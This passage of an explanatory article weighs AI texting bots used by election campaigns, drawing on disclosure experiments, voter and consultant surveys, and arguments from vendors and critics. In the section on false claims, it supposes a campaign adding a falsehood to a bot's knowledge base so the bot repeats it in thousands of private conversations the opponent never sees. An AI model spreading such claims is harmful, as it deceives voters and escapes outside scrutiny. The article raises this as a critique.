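The July experiment can't show whether it would, because everyone had to complete two rounds of chat before continuing. Only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a notice quit before the chat began, but participants were being paid, which gave them a reason to stay. The earlier disclosure test by Chen and colleagues had the same limitation.

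Convos could test whether saying "I'm an AI" in the opening text changes the reply rate. It could send those words to a random half of a list and send the other half the same text without them. For the second half, the bot would disclose that it's an AI in its first reply. The company would have to run the test in a state that doesn't require bots to identify themselves in the first message. With 1.1 million people, as in Wisconsin, it could reliably detect a change in the reply rate from 0.90% to 0.95%.

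The company would also need to count messages from everyone it texted, not just compare the length of the conversations. Suppose 1,000 people reply to the unlabeled text and send an average of four messages, while 700 reply to the labeled one and send an average of five. The labeled conversations are longer, as Missey observed, but only because people who would have sent fewer messages didn't reply, and the campaign gets 3,500 messages instead of 4,000. No vendor appears to have published a test like this.

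### What voters and consultants tell pollsters

Few surveys ask about anything close to a texting bot. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports one that did, from April 2024. Of the Americans surveyed, 68% were worried about campaigns automating their interactions, and 64% thought it violated the norms of campaigning. The figures for deceptive robocalls were almost the same.

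Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that in May 2026, 74% of Americans wanted campaigns always to disclose when AI writes or edits their messages, while 3.5% thought campaigns should never have to. 45% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write things like websites, ads and canvassing scripts, while 11% said they would be more likely.

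People probably overstate how much a campaign's use of a bot would affect their vote. In another study, Jungherr and colleagues told 4,451 partisans and independents about deceptive uses of AI by one of the parties. Participants disapproved but didn't rate the party lower, even when they opposed it. The 2026 experiment found more distrust, perhaps because it named no party, so participants had no loyalties to weigh against their dislike of the method.

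The backlash may instead fall on AI companies. In a separate experiment, Jungherr and colleagues found that 38% of people who had read about deceptive campaign uses wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who hadn't.

Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. That is quite different from getting an unexpected text from a campaign's bot, because these voters would choose which chatbot to use and when.

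Political consultants also care about disclosure. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members of the consultants' association, had no question on texting bots. The closest question was about an ad with realistic AI audio of a candidate reading a quote the candidate had really given in print. This was ethical according to 48% of respondents if the ad disclosed the AI, and 14% if it didn't. A bot that writes as the candidate goes further, because the candidate never said the words. Two thirds of the consultants, and 53% of the Republicans among them, wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns.

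Campaign professionals seem to use AI much more readily behind the scenes than with voters. In a survey published by the newsletter Anchor Change, 87% used AI at least several times a week, but only 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters.

### Should a bot talk to voters at all?

Josh Justice, who runs the peer-to-peer platform Peerly, told Javaid that it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. A disclaimer would make the practice "a lot better," he said, but using AI "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing." He accepts AI that analyzes data or guides volunteers. Peerly sells software for people who text voters, so bots that replace those people compete with its business.

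Tom Carroll, whose company sells such bots, described Convos as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and told Wisconsin Public Radio that it does what grassroots groups have always wanted to do, on a larger scale. His description addresses complaints about speed or quality, but not Justice's complaint. A volunteer who gives up an evening to text for Ruiz shows Dana, the invented voter, that somebody thinks Ruiz is worth the trouble, while a bot's text doesn't show this because the bot would text for any paying client.

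Peer-to-peer texting had already lost some of this, since volunteers clicked through hundreds of messages that software had filled in. Justice's argument is stronger for the replies, which volunteers wrote themselves, but weaker for a campaign without volunteers, where voters may get no reply without a bot.

Ben Haynes, a campaign consultant, holds a view similar to Justice's. He told Deseret News that candidates should limit their use of AI even if voters can no longer detect it, because politics should be about people. Carroll told the same outlet that AI outreach will work only if campaigns are open about it. Campaigns can also use AI to support their volunteers, as Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, did when he used chatbots to help organize his.

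### A channel that people already hate

Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told Javaid she doesn't think AI should be used to "rescue channels that people already hate." She would rather use it to find new ways of reaching people. Her nonprofit, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, has some interest in steering campaigns toward other channels. But voters' complaints support her view. Stefanie Party, the voter in Cleveland, gets up to five political texts a day, and they make her feel "super, super annoyed."

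Missey responds that campaigns annoy people by sending "a big block of information followed by a link," and that a conversation is better. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whose nonprofit works to get conservative campaigns to adopt new technology, expects AI to make campaigns "more interactive, more responsive and more personalized."

They may be right about the people who reply. But in Wisconsin about 99 out of 100 people didn't reply, and for them the bot's opening text was one more political message. If bots make texting more attractive to campaigns, those people could get more texts.

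### False claims in thousands of conversations

Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication and new technology at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called the bots a "slippery slope." Scheufele, who has no evident commercial stake in texting, told Wisconsin Public Radio that people could always spread misinformation, but that before AI it was very hard to do so at scale while responding to events almost in real time. In a Marist survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

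Joe Bachman, who co-founded Defend Our Courts and wanted Taylor to win, said the aim was to educate voters. Carroll defended the Convos bot by saying it relied only on the group's data, but the bot could still mislead voters if that data is misleading. A campaign could add a false claim about an opponent to the knowledge base in the morning, and the bot could repeat it to thousands of people by evening. The opponent might never see those conversations and so couldn't rebut the claim.

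The campaign could correct an honest mistake just as quickly and text the correction to everyone who had received the error, which would be harder with volunteers. There appear to be no reports of a texting bot spreading a deliberate falsehood in 2026, though such a falsehood would be hard to discover because the conversations are private.

### Quick answers and small campaigns

Supporters of the bots argue that they benefit voters as well as campaigns. Aaron Sheeks, whose company aKillion sells them, told Javaid that the goal was to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter." Wilson said generative AI "helps campaigns do more with less," which matters most to candidates who can't pay for a large staff.

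Parsi's account is more persuasive than the vendors' because he disliked AI and used it anyway, though as a candidate he had an interest in defending that decision. CBS News described the bots as a way to talk with far more voters than staff and volunteers could reach in person.

It is unclear whether voters felt listened to, as Parsi hoped, because no vendor appears to have published a survey of voters who texted with its bot. A bot can answer Dana at midnight, but she may not feel heard if nobody from the campaign ever reads her messages. A campaign could ask a random sample of voters whether they felt heard a week after they texted with the bot. The sample should include those who stopped after one message, since people who chat for an hour are likely to be the most satisfied.
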